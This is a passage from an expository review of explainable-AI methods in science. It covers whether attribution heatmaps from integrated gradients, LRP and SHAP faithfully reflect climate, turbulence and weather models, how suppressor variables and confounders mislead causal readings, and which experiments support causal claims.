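In *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (Barnes, Toms and colleagues, 2020), the correct explanation was not known in advance. The network estimated the year from a climate simulation's map of that year's temperature or precipitation. The simulations used similar greenhouse gas emissions but came from different climate models, each with its own natural fluctuations. The network therefore had to find changes that stood out from both the differences between models and the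 natural fluctuations. Barnes and colleagues interpreted the regions with high relevance as "reliable indicators" of the change that emissions and other outside influences had forced on the climate.

### What else could produce the match?

How much a match should change someone's mind depends on how often it would occur anyway:

$$\frac{P(\text{relies}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{does not rely}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{relies})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{does not rely})} \times \frac{P(\text{relies})}{P(\text{does not rely})}$$

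Suppose that a heatmap would highlight a storm 95% of the time if the network relied on the storm, and 80% of the time if it didn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the network relied on the storm should raise that estimate to only 54% after seeing the storm highlighted.

One reason for a high chance of a match is that the formula may favour strong anomalies. With a baseline of average weather, which is zero once the modeller has subtracted the mean, integrated gradients multiplies each anomaly by its average gradient $\bar g_i$:

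$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\,\bar g_i$$

If the average gradient has the same value $c$ everywhere, then $\mathrm{IG}_i = c\,x_i$, and the heatmap is the anomaly map scaled by $c$. A network that averages all the cells of a map has equal gradients everywhere. Its heatmap for an El Niño month would show the full El Niño pattern, although shuffling the cells wouldn't change its output.

The gradients don't have to be equal for this to happen. Taking logarithms of the sizes gives

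$$\log|\mathrm{IG}_i| = \log|x_i| + \log|\bar g_i|$$

If the two terms on the right are uncorrelated and have equal variance across cells, the correlation between the left side and $\log|x_i|$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. A heatmap can therefore closely resemble the weather even if the network is no more sensitive to the storm than to other areas.

Input times gradient and LRP-0 multiply by the input in the same way, but the El Niño study used other rules. Toms and colleagues applied the positive-only rule in the upper layers and the $w^2$ rule at the input, which makes a cell's share of the relevance depend on its weights and not on its anomaly. Their network had eight units in its first hidden layer, so every heatmap was a mixture of eight fixed patterns. The shift in relevance between 1987 and 1998 must therefore come from a change in how relevance was divided among those units, which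 is better evidence than a copy of the anomaly map would be. Strong anomalies could still have shaped the eight patterns during training, because each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input.

A heatmap may also highlight fronts and vortex boundaries because it traces edges in the input. Both are sharp changes that an edge detector can find without any information about the network, as one did with the outlines of the altered digits. If the heatmap still follows the front after a researcher randomises the network's weights, it is tracing the input.

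Sometimes the network uses something else in the same place as the known feature. A cold front brings a drop in temperature, a change of wind, a trough of low pressure and often rain. Relevance could fall on the front even if the network used only the trough. Saying that this network "uses the front" would suggest that it could recognise a front without a trough.

Finally, experts may select the heatmaps that look right through their choice of training settings as well as propagation rule. Barnes and colleagues report choosing training settings that gave both high accuracy and "interpretable patterns", though they add that their conclusions held for other settings.

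Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested how expertise affects trust in an explanation. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether to recommend various image classifiers, and showed them an invented heatmap and fidelity score for each one. Some heatmaps highlighted the right part of the image but had a very low fidelity score, and others highlighted the wrong part but had a high score. People who knew the subject, such as doctors looking at chest X-rays, based their trust on whether the heatmap highlighted the right part, while people who didn't know it tended to follow the fidelity score. The study was small and the scores were extreme, but the experts gave more weight to agreement with their own knowledge than to the fidelity score.

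Each of these explanations suggests a check:

| Possible cause of the match | Check |
|---|---|
| Strong anomalies | See how well the anomaly map alone matches the feature |
| Edges in the input | Do the same with an edge detector and with an untrained network's heatmap |
| Another feature in the same place | Find or construct cases where the two features occur apart |
| Selection by an expert | Fix the rule, baseline and settings before looking at any heatmaps |

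### Turbulence near a wall

Some of the most detailed work on correspondence concerns turbulent flow along solid surfaces, which causes much of the drag on vehicles. Researchers describe the flow by its fluctuations around the average velocity: $u$ along the flow, $v$ away from the wall and $w$ sideways. They have long recognised three kinds of structure:

- **Streaks** are long regions of unusually fast or slow flow. The usual criterion is that $\sqrt{u^2 + w^2}$ exceeds a threshold.
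- **Intense stress events** are regions where the product $|uv|$ is large. Most of the important ones are ejections, which carry slow fluid away from the wall, or sweeps, which carry fast fluid towards it.
- **Vortices** are regions where rotation is stronger than shear.

In *Identifying regions of importance in wall-bounded turbulence through explainable deep learning* (Cremades, Hoyas and colleagues, 2023), a network predicted the flow a short time ahead with an error of about 2%. The researchers used SHAP to score each intense stress event in a simulated channel. Ejections received 75% of the total score and sweeps 22%. Events that carried more stress scored higher, but mainly because they were larger. After dividing stress and score by volume, the researchers found practically no correlation.

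They then scored every point in measurements from a water tank and outlined the regions whose scores exceeded a threshold. These regions overlapped with the intense stress events by about 70%. Cremades and colleagues emphasised the other 30% as a sign that the network's important regions were partly new. But the 70% also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. The tank data counted the flow as "intense" wherever $|uv|$ exceeded 0.54 times the product of the typical sizes of $u$ and $v$. If $u$ and $v$ were independent and normally distributed, about 39% of the flow would meet that criterion, so a randomly placed region would overlap by about that much.

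Cremades, Hoyas and Vinuesa (2024), in *Classically studied coherent structures only paint a partial picture of wall-bounded turbulence*, extended the point-by-point scores to a simulated three-dimensional channel. About 60% of the selected volume lay in intense stress events. Almost 90% lay in streaks between roughly 10 and 50 wall units from the wall, and about 20% lay in vortices near the centre of the channel. A wall unit is a small length that depends on viscosity and friction. The researchers describe the method as an objective way to find the most important regions, without preconceptions about what a structure should look like.

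The method has no built-in definition of a streak, but its formula does have preferences. As Reverte-Badillo, Cremades and colleagues (2026) explain in *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence*, these scores are integrated gradients with a baseline of zero fluctuation. The score for each velocity component is therefore zero wherever that component's fluctuation is zero. They also explain the network's prediction error, not the predicted flow:

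$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big(F_k(x) - t_k\big)^2$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is a predicted value and $t_k$ is the true one from the simulation (the researchers also multiply by a constant). By completeness, the scores add up to the error for the real input minus the error for an input without fluctuations. A large negative score means an input value helped reduce the error.

A very simple network shows what to expect from this formula. Suppose that it only carries the pattern of fluctuations downstream, unchanged, so that each input value $x_i$ reappears at one output point, where the true later value is $t_i$. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

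$$\phi_i = x_i \int_0^1 2\,(\alpha x_i - t_i)\,d\alpha = x_i^2 - 2x_i t_i$$

If the flow hardly changes on the way, $t_i$ is close to $x_i$ and the score is close to $-x_i^2$, whose size is the energy of the fluctuation. This network's heatmap would therefore highlight the most energetic fluid, including streaks, which are energetic by definition, even though the network contains nothing about how streaks form or break up.

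The data fit this account well. In the slower of the two simulated channels that Reverte-Badillo and colleagues analysed, the selected fluid inside classical structures had 3.4 to 7 times the average energy of fluid at the same height. Energetic fluid was much more likely to be selected than weak fluid, often by orders of magnitude. Classical structures and selected regions together fill at most a quarter of the flow at any height, yet in part of the near-wall region more than 90% of the selected fluid belongs to a classical structure. This overlap is certainly not due to chance, but a preference for energetic fluid could explain most of it.

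### Unexpected flow and matched energy

Reverte-Badillo and colleagues then asked what distinguishes the selected fluid that classical definitions miss. They compared the scores with conditional surprisal, which measures how unexpected the flow's next step was:

$$S = -\log p(Y \mid X)$$

$X$ is the velocity along the flow at one point, and $Y$ is the velocity a short time later at a point slightly downstream, to allow for the average motion. A change has high surprisal if it is rare for fluid with that starting velocity. The researchers calculated surprisal from the simulation, so it does not depend on the network.

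Energetic fluid might also change in more unexpected ways, which alone would create a link between surprisal and selection. To remove this effect, the researchers grouped the points by height and into eight energy bands. Within each band, they compared how often the method selected points with above-median and below-median surprisal, then combined the results across bands. The table covers the layer 5 to 12 wall units from the wall. Its two columns are for channels with different Reynolds numbers, which measure how strongly inertia dominates viscosity. The last two rows are from a separate comparison of boundaries between fast and slow fluid.

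| Ratio | Reynolds number 125 | Reynolds number 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of unexpected against expected fluid outside classical structures, energy matched | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| The same inside classical structures | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Highly unexpected flow at boundaries in selected regions against other boundaries | 3.07 | 3.22 |
| The same, energy matched | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Outside the classical structures, unexpected fluid was about 11 and 5 times more likely to be selected than expected fluid with similar energy, so differences in energy cannot explain these ratios.

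The boundary comparison had a different result. It follows up *Unveiling wing turbulence dynamics through explainable deep learning* (Molina-Casino, Cremades and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same kind of analysis to simulated flow over a wing. As the flow slowed towards the rear of the wing, the share of total importance in structures that joined fast and slow fluid grew from 20% to 67%. The scores were highest near the surface between the fast and slow fluid, where $u$ is zero. Since the score for $u$ must also be zero there, the importance comes from the other two velocity components. In the channels, Reverte-Badillo and colleagues found that highly unexpected flow was about three times as common at such boundaries as at others. But when they compared boundaries with similar energy and gave each one equal weight, the remaining excess was too small to distinguish from zero. The original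 difference was mostly due to the selected boundaries being in energetic surroundings.

Energy matching does not remove every built-in connection between selection and surprisal, because the error $M$ contains the true later flow, on which surprisal also depends. In the simple network, if a fluctuation changes by $d_i$ on its way downstream, the score becomes $-x_i^2 - 2x_i d_i$. Suppose $x_i = 1.5$ and points are selected when the score's magnitude exceeds 4. If the fluctuation doesn't change, the magnitude is 2.25 and the point is not selected. If it grows by 0.8, the magnitude is 4.65 and the point is selected. At equal energy, the formula therefore favours some of the fluid that is about to change.

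This is probably only part of the explanation, because surprisal concerns changes in $u$ alone, whereas the selected fluid outside classical structures tends to have a weak $u$ and a strong $w$. Still, the size of the change accounts for much of the result. In the slower channel, a randomly chosen selected point had a higher surprisal than a comparable unselected one 88% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. The figure fell to 63% among points whose velocity had also changed by a similar amount.

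Between 12 and 20 wall units from the wall, selected fluid outside classical structures filled only about 0.2% of the flow in the slower channel and had less than 1% of the total attribution. Most of it lay close to a classical structure, but the ratio for the slower channel was still 8.8 when the researchers also matched for distance to the nearest structure and local velocity gradient.

Reverte-Badillo and colleagues nevertheless think that the scores identify physical phenomena and not only quirks of one model. They point out that surprisal is independent of the network and that the main findings recur at both Reynolds numbers. The recurrence is weaker support than it seems, because the scores at both come from the same formula and type of network, so an effect of the formula would recur too. The researchers acknowledge that the scores describe contributions to a trained model's error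 and do not measure a region's influence on the flow. They suggest measuring that influence by disturbing selected regions and comparable unselected ones.

### The evidence from drag control

Molina-Casino and colleagues call the selected structures "physically meaningful rather than merely statistical" because of an experiment in reducing drag. In *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning* (Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues, 2025), a learning program controlled small jets of fluid at the wall of a simulated channel. The researchers trained several versions, each with a different reward:

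| The reward is for reducing | Reduction in drag |
|---|---|
| Total size of the SHAP scores | 33.7% |
| Drag itself | 31.9% |
| Intense stress events | 26.9% |
| Streaks | 20.9% |

A program can reduce drag more when it is rewarded for something other than drag reduction. Beneitez and colleagues suggest that this is because the program has data on only part of the flow, so an indirect reward can guide its learning better than rewarding drag reduction itself.

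The streak reward serves as a control because it measures the total strength of the $u$ and $w$ fluctuations. If the SHAP scores were only a stand-in for that strength, the two rewards should have performed about equally. They didn't, which counts against the simplest version of the energy explanation. A reward based on the full fluctuation energy, including $v$, would be a stricter comparison.

The result also depends on which quantity the scores explain. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (Tonti and Vinuesa, 2026) compared three rewards based on SHAP. The best one combined scores from a network that predicts wall friction and a network that predicts pressure fluctuations at the wall, and it reduced drag by 34.4%. It did better overall than a reward based on predictions of future velocity, which the studies of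 structures explain.

These experiments are good evidence that the scores contain useful information about the flow. They don't test whether the forecasting network relies on streaks or ejections, since nobody removed those structures from its input and measured how its forecast changed.

### A storm in Aurora

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, studied the small version of Aurora, a large AI model of the atmosphere. They changed the model's input for only one storm, the Great Storm of 1987, which struck north-western Europe. They used the epsilon rule of LRP with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

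In the heatmaps, relevance for temperature, wind and pressure clustered around the storm's head and fronts. In a comparison case, it followed fixed geography such as the mountains of Scandinavia. Relevance also connected surface wind with internal features for the upper troposphere, at about 150 hPa. Kasteleyn and Lucic take this as a sign that Aurora has learned the vertical structure of storms without explicit instruction.

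However, Kasteleyn and Lucic started relevance from the activations for Europe in the middle of the network, not from a forecast quantity. The heatmap therefore divides up the sum of those activations, which has no obvious meteorological meaning. The result would be easier to interpret if they had started from the forecast pressure at the storm's centre.

To test the heatmap, they masked the 1% of pixels with the highest relevance in a sector covering the North Atlantic and Europe. They then masked a random 1% and compared how much each mask changed the output:

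$$\frac{\text{mean squared change with the LRP mask}}{\text{mean squared change with the random mask}} = \frac{5.30 \times 10^4}{1.60 \times 10^4} = 3.31$$

The paper defines the output as the forecast of sea-level pressure over Europe, but it also describes these figures as errors in "latent reconstruction". The measure squares the changes, so taking the square root gives a typical change about 1.8 times as large with the LRP mask.

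This supports a modest conclusion: for this storm, the selected pixels together affected the output more than the same number of randomly scattered pixels. It is weak evidence that Aurora relies on the storm's fronts or vertical structure, because several simpler masks might have done as well:

- **The strongest anomalies.** If masking replaces a pixel with an average value, it changes a strong anomaly more than a weak one. Any mask that covers the storm would then have a large effect, with or without LRP.
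- **Random clusters.** High-relevance pixels lie together, so masking them removes a whole feature. Scattered random pixels leave most features visible, and the network may fill the gaps from neighbouring pixels. A fair comparison would move the LRP mask, with its shape intact, to other places.
- **Random pixels within Europe.** The test measures the effect over Europe, but only about 38% of the grid cells in the search sector are in the target region. Suppose that pixels elsewhere had no effect, and that the squared changes simply added up. Choosing random pixels inside the target region would then give a ratio of 2.6 against random pixels from the whole sector, without any information about the storm.

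The last calculation is rough, but it shows how much of the 3.31 could come from location alone. Kasteleyn and Lucic present the work as an initial audit and list the single storm and the small model among its limitations. In a separate analysis of Aurora's internal activations, they found that seasons formed distinct groups but that storm days did not separate clearly from calm ones. That doesn't contradict the heatmap, but it doesn't further support the idea that Aurora represents storms as a distinct kind of weather.

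### Plausible heatmaps and faithful ones

A heatmap that highlights a weather front is plausible because it looks right to a meteorologist, but its fidelity depends on whether it reflects what the network does. One experiment shows how easily someone aiming for a plausible explanation can produce one that is unfaithful to the network.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers on pictures of clothing pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. They added shortcuts that helped to predict the type of clothing during training: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. Some classifiers then received extra training to encourage them to use the clothing. One approach changes the explanation, by adding a penalty to the usual training loss when the heatmap $E$ doesn't fit the outline of the clothing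 $\tilde E$:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{explanation}}(E, \tilde E)$$

Another changes the data, for example by also training the classifier on pictures of the clothing alone.

Penalising the heatmap increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the researchers broke the link between shortcut and clothing, classifiers trained this way were at most 1.6 points more accurate on average than ones without the extra training. Changing the data raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. Neither approach reliably improved fidelity, which the researchers measured by replacing pixels in order of their scores. Dembinsky and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think such training can still help when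 the target comes from sound causal or physical knowledge.

The researchers combined both approaches to retrain a classifier that had learned to use the coloured square. Afterwards, the classifier was more accurate without the square, relied more on the clothing and had much more plausible heatmaps. But the heatmaps' fidelity fell for every explanation method the researchers tried. They interpret this to mean that the training shifted the heatmaps towards the clothing more than it shifted the classifier's behaviour.

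These classifiers are small and their shortcuts are artificial, but scientists who choose a heatmap because it fits the physics are also selecting for plausibility, even if they don't specially train the model for it.

Choosing an explanation method because its heatmaps look right to experts can also hide a fault in the classifier. When a classifier relies on the coloured square, a faithful heatmap highlights the square, and an expert would probably say it looks wrong. If the expert then switches to a method whose heatmap highlights the clothing, the classifier will still depend on the square, but the heatmap will no longer show this.

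## Can an explanation of a model show what causes what in the world?

Even if a heatmap passes every test of fidelity and the network does rely on the highlighted physical feature, that feature may not affect the outcome being predicted. A reader could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what causes the outcome, even from a perfect explanation of the network.

### Inputs that only cancel noise

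The simplest example comes from brain recordings, in Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One electrode picks up a brain signal $s$ together with a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. Another electrode picks up only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The best model for recovering the signal is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which returns $s$ exactly. If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. The formulas for the different methods then give these scores:

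| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Input times gradient, LRP-0, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients with a baseline of (3, 3) | 1 | 0 |

The scores of 4 and −3 are faithful to the model. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 1 to 4, which matches the score of −3. Yet $x_2$ has no statistical relationship with the signal, and a model that had only $x_2$ could do no better than chance. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

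Suppressors work because the signal and the disturbance both feed into $x_1$:

$$s \to x_1 \leftarrow d$$

A variable with two causes, like $x_1$, is called a collider. The signal and the disturbance are unrelated in general, but they become related once we know $x_1$. If $x_1$ is 4, a disturbance of 3 means the signal is 1, and a disturbance of 1 means it is 3. This effect is called collider bias, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes it and suppression as "two sides of the same coin".

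*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age to detect unusual readings. An explanation method then gives age a score, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to age.

A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from the 2013 paper, the best classifier gives the uninformative electrode twice the weight of the informative one. The informative electrode has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the uninformative one 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. Multiplying each weight by its input reverses the ranking here, because the uninformative electrode's readings vary much less, so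 its typical score is a little under half that of the other electrode.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case for two features. Only the first contains the signal, and the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The weights of the best linear classifier are in the ratio

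$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

so the second feature has a weight whenever the noise is correlated. Integrated gradients gives it a score of $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$, which is zero only if the feature equals its baseline. (The paper prints a formula with squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the conclusion holds.) Deletion tests don't expose the problem. Removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse, so the test confirms that it matters.

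Haufe and Meinecke's remedy for linear models is to calculate the covariance of each input with the model's output across the data. In the two-electrode example, this covariance is the variance of the signal for $x_1$ and zero for $x_2$. Neuroscientists still use this remedy, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. The last row of the table shows another remedy, which uses a baseline with the same disturbance as the input but no signal, so only $x_1$ gets credit. Both remedies need information that the model doesn't contain, because calculating the covariance requires data and choosing the baseline requires knowing which part of the input is noise.

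### Are such scores wrong?

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, looked for the same problem in nonlinear networks. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images and trained three types of model to tell the classes apart. Since they had placed the shapes, they knew which pixels carried information about the class. They made one version with noise that was independent from pixel to pixel and another with smoothed noise. In the smoothed version, a background pixel was correlated with the noise covering a nearby shape, so it could act as a suppressor.

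One study tested 16 attribution methods, including LRP and integrated gradients, on images of shapes with smoothed noise. In most cases, the noise moved attribution away from the shapes. The effect was strongest when the shapes could move and rotate, and in that setting a simple edge detector beat nearly every method.

Suppressors probably account for part of this, but the comparison also changed how visible the shapes were. In the task with moving shapes, the shape made up 57.5% of the mixture with independent noise but only 37.5% with smoothed noise. Smoothed noise also has few sharp edges of its own, which made the edge detector's job easy. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concedes that it is "hard to estimate" how often suppressors distort explanations in practice.

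In the 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a method should call a feature important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. LRP and integrated gradients both fail this requirement. One can reply that they were designed to describe the model, and the model does subtract $x_2$. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second electrode breaks needs the score of −3, but that score would mislead a neuroscientist looking for the source of the signal.

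The requirement is also too strict if applied to one feature at a time. In one of Clark and colleagues' tasks, images in one class have two bright shapes or two dark ones, and images in the other class have one of each. Each shape is bright half of the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class, although the two shapes together determine it. Clark and colleagues avoid this difficulty by also counting pixels that they had linked to the class when they built the data, which nobody can do with data from the real world.

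### The same model from different causes

Even a feature that is strongly associated with the target may have no effect on it. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction of $y$ is $0.8x$, however the correlation arose:

| How the data arose | Score of $x$ at $x = 1$, baseline 0 | Change in $y$ if someone raises $x$ by 1 |
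|---|---|---|
| $x \to y$ (a mutation increases the risk of a disease) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $y \to x$ (a disease produces a symptom) | 0.8 | 0 |
| $x \leftarrow u \to y$ (a hidden cause $u$ affects both) | 0.8 | 0 |

The data have the same distribution in all three rows, so training produces the same model and the same explanation. A model can predict a disease very well from its symptoms, but suppressing a symptom would change the prediction and leave the patient ill. The hidden cause in the last row is called a confounder. For example, the source of an image may determine both its watermark and what it is likely to show. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that neither models nor attribution methods can tell these cases apart, which leaves the decision to experts in the subject.

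*FADO* (2026) attempts to estimate the effects of interventions from a table of data. It trains a network on many simulated datasets whose true effects are known, then applies the network to new data. This may help when the data contain clues about what causes what. The example above contains no such clues, so any preference for one row would have to come from the assumptions behind the simulations.

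A climate study shows how the ambiguity arises. In *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on global maps of sea surface temperature to predict whether the air near Seattle would be warmer or cooler than usual three months later. Its accuracy was 62% across all test months and 82% across the tenth in which it was most confident. The average LRP heatmap for 63 confident, correct predictions highlighted the El Niño region of the tropical Pacific, but one of the individual heatmaps instead highlighted a small area of the eastern Pacific at middle latitudes.

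The three-month gap rules out reverse causation, because Seattle's weather cannot affect the ocean three months earlier. But it doesn't rule out a common cause. The heatmap would look the same whether the small area warms the air that later reaches Seattle or El Niño affects both the area and Seattle through the atmosphere. If El Niño is the cause, cooling the area would not change Seattle's temperature.

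Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method "alone does not account for causation" and recommend following it with research into the physical mechanism. A causal reading is credible for the tropical Pacific because meteorologists already knew that El Niño affects temperatures at middle latitudes. Researchers could test the smaller area by changing its temperature in a physics-based climate model and seeing whether Seattle's temperature responds.

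### Changing an input and changing the world

Attributions can describe one causal relationship, the effect of a model's inputs on its output. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the inputs cause the output whatever the relationships among the real quantities they represent. In the Seattle study, the temperature of the Pacific is a real quantity, and the number in the data file is an input. Overwriting the number changes only the forecast, whereas heating the ocean would change the number and could also change other inputs and the weather.

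In the two-electrode example, editing $x_2$ from 3 to 4 in the file lowers the output from 1 to 0. But if the disturbance itself grows from 3 to 4, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays at 1. The brain signal doesn't change in either case.

This distinction matters for Shapley values, which need a value for the model's output when only some features are present. Let $S$ be the set of features present, $x_S$ their actual values and $X_{\bar S}$ the remaining features, which vary as they do in the data. There are two common definitions:

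$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The interventional version fixes the features in $S$ and draws the others from the whole dataset, as if someone had typed in the fixed values. The conditional version draws the others only from cases in which the features in $S$ have those values, so it preserves the correlations between features.

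Janzing and colleagues compare them on the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. At $(1, 1)$ the output is 1 and its average is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide:

| Version | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the interventional version correct, but they say it is causal only for the model's calculation.

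### True to the model or true to the data

The interventional version, however, evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. Sarpong and Commey cite Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that this can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features and prefer conditional values for managing risk.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They illustrate the interventional version with a bank's model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set them to their average values one at a time, and recorded how much the predicted risk fell. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

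That result was close to inevitable. The model's log odds of default are a linear function of the features, and for a linear function with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional score is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

This is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature $i$ is set to its average. It is also the integrated gradients score with the average as the baseline. The experiment shows which features an applicant would have to change to get a favorable prediction, but not whether changing them would make the applicant more likely to repay.

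For the conditional version, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 and some noise. They trained a lasso model, a kind of linear regression that sets many weights to zero. Ranking the genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores.

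A lasso model often selects one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest. If it selects the wrong one, the interventional version gives the true cause no credit, whereas the conditional version spreads credit over the group. The conditional version therefore produces a better shortlist, but it doesn't identify the cause within the group. Changing the model can have a similar effect. The interventional version also spread credit when used with elastic net, a regression method that shares weight among correlated features.

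Chen and colleagues also give a case where crediting an unused feature is useful. They predicted deaths within five years from health survey data, using a model that didn't include body mass index. The conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features the model did include. Conditional scores could similarly reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute its designers left out.

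But conditional scores don't solve the problem of suppressors. Suppose the brain signal and the disturbance are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. For the inputs of 4 and 3, the conditional scores are 0.7 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_2$. The second electrode now appears to support the prediction, although it is still unrelated to the signal.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, in which changing one feature also changes the features that depend on it. It separates a feature's direct effect from its indirect effect through other features. In the electrode example, increasing the disturbance by 1 lowers the output by 1 through $x_2$ and raises it by 1 through $x_1$. But the method requires at least partial knowledge of the causal relationships among the features, and it still explains the model's prediction, not the real outcome.

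### Equally accurate models, different explanations

When two grid cells always had the same value, several networks could make identical predictions but have different explanation scores. The same problem occurs when features are less strongly correlated. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) trained ten models on each of 81 simulated datasets, keeping models whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. In one dataset, a feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another.

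This is called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Noise and small samples make it worse because they leave more models that fit the data about equally well.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP, LIME or both, and found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about real relationships, such as what makes customers leave. In leading journals, the figure was 16.1%.

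They then measured how well explanations recover the true effects in simulated data, using two definitions:

- **Direction alignment** is checked one feature at a time. The researchers change the feature slightly, hold the others fixed, and see whether its score and the true outcome move in the same direction. The result is the share of such changes for which they agree. If the true outcome hardly moves, the score has to stay almost unchanged too.
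- **Strength alignment** compares two rankings of the features by importance, one from the trained model and one from applying the same explanation method to the true formula. With $n$ features and a difference of $D_j$ between the two ranks of feature $j$, it is the rank correlation

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j D_j^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Alignment was high on average for both methods but much lower on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment fell to about 0.5. LIME's direction alignment also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Each increase of five percentage points in model accuracy raised SHAP's direction alignment by about 0.10. But some highly accurate models still had misleading explanations, and correlated features were the main cause in the data.

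These results come from favourable conditions. In every simulation the features produce the outcome, so there are no hidden confounders and no features that are symptoms of the outcome. The true ranking also comes from SHAP, so the measure of strength assumes SHAP's definition of importance and mainly tests whether the model learned the right formula. Real business data could easily give worse results.

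Researchers with real data don't have the true formula, but they can check whether equally accurate models give similar explanations. In the simulations, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with strength alignment, but only 0.33 with direction alignment. Agreement between their predictions correlated at 0.09 with strength alignment. Disagreement between explanations is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because a confounder that affects the data will distort every accurate model's explanations in the same way.

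### From an explanation to a discovery

Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use explanations to propose hypotheses, not to validate them, and cite studies that did this. Zhang and Luo (2023) used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a statistical method that compares otherwise similar cases. This is an improvement, although the estimates still depend on having measured the important confounders. Senoner and colleagues (2022) used SHAP to find production settings that might affect quality in a factory, then tested these hypotheses in practice. In the study of pancreatic tissue, heatmaps likewise led to separate measurements.

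Successful cases don't show how often such hypotheses fail, or whether a simple table of correlations would have led to the same ones. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment partly answers the first question. Both Shapley rankings found more of the 40 causal genes than a random order would have, so a laboratory testing genes from the top of either list would have saved some effort. It would still have had to test them, because some genes near the top had no effect on the drug response.

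## Which experiments support a causal claim about a model?

Researchers can find out what affects a network's forecast by changing its inputs or internal signals and running it again. These experiments can't show whether the Pacific affects Seattle's weather, because they test only the network. Some of them support much stronger causal claims than others.

### What the claim has to specify

Suppose someone claims that a weather model deepens hurricanes by using an internal signal for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. A convincing test needs five things:

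| Needed | In this example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stated intervention | Reset the signal to its level on a calm day | "Using" the signal could mean anything |
| A predicted effect | The forecast storm deepens less | Any change in the output can pass for success |
| Matched controls | Reset other signals that are equally strong in the same storm | Any disturbance of that size might weaken the storm |
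| A dose-response curve | Larger changes to the signal have larger effects | One setting may be a lucky choice or may break the model |
| Repetition | Many storms, including some that played no part in choosing the settings | The storm may be unusual |

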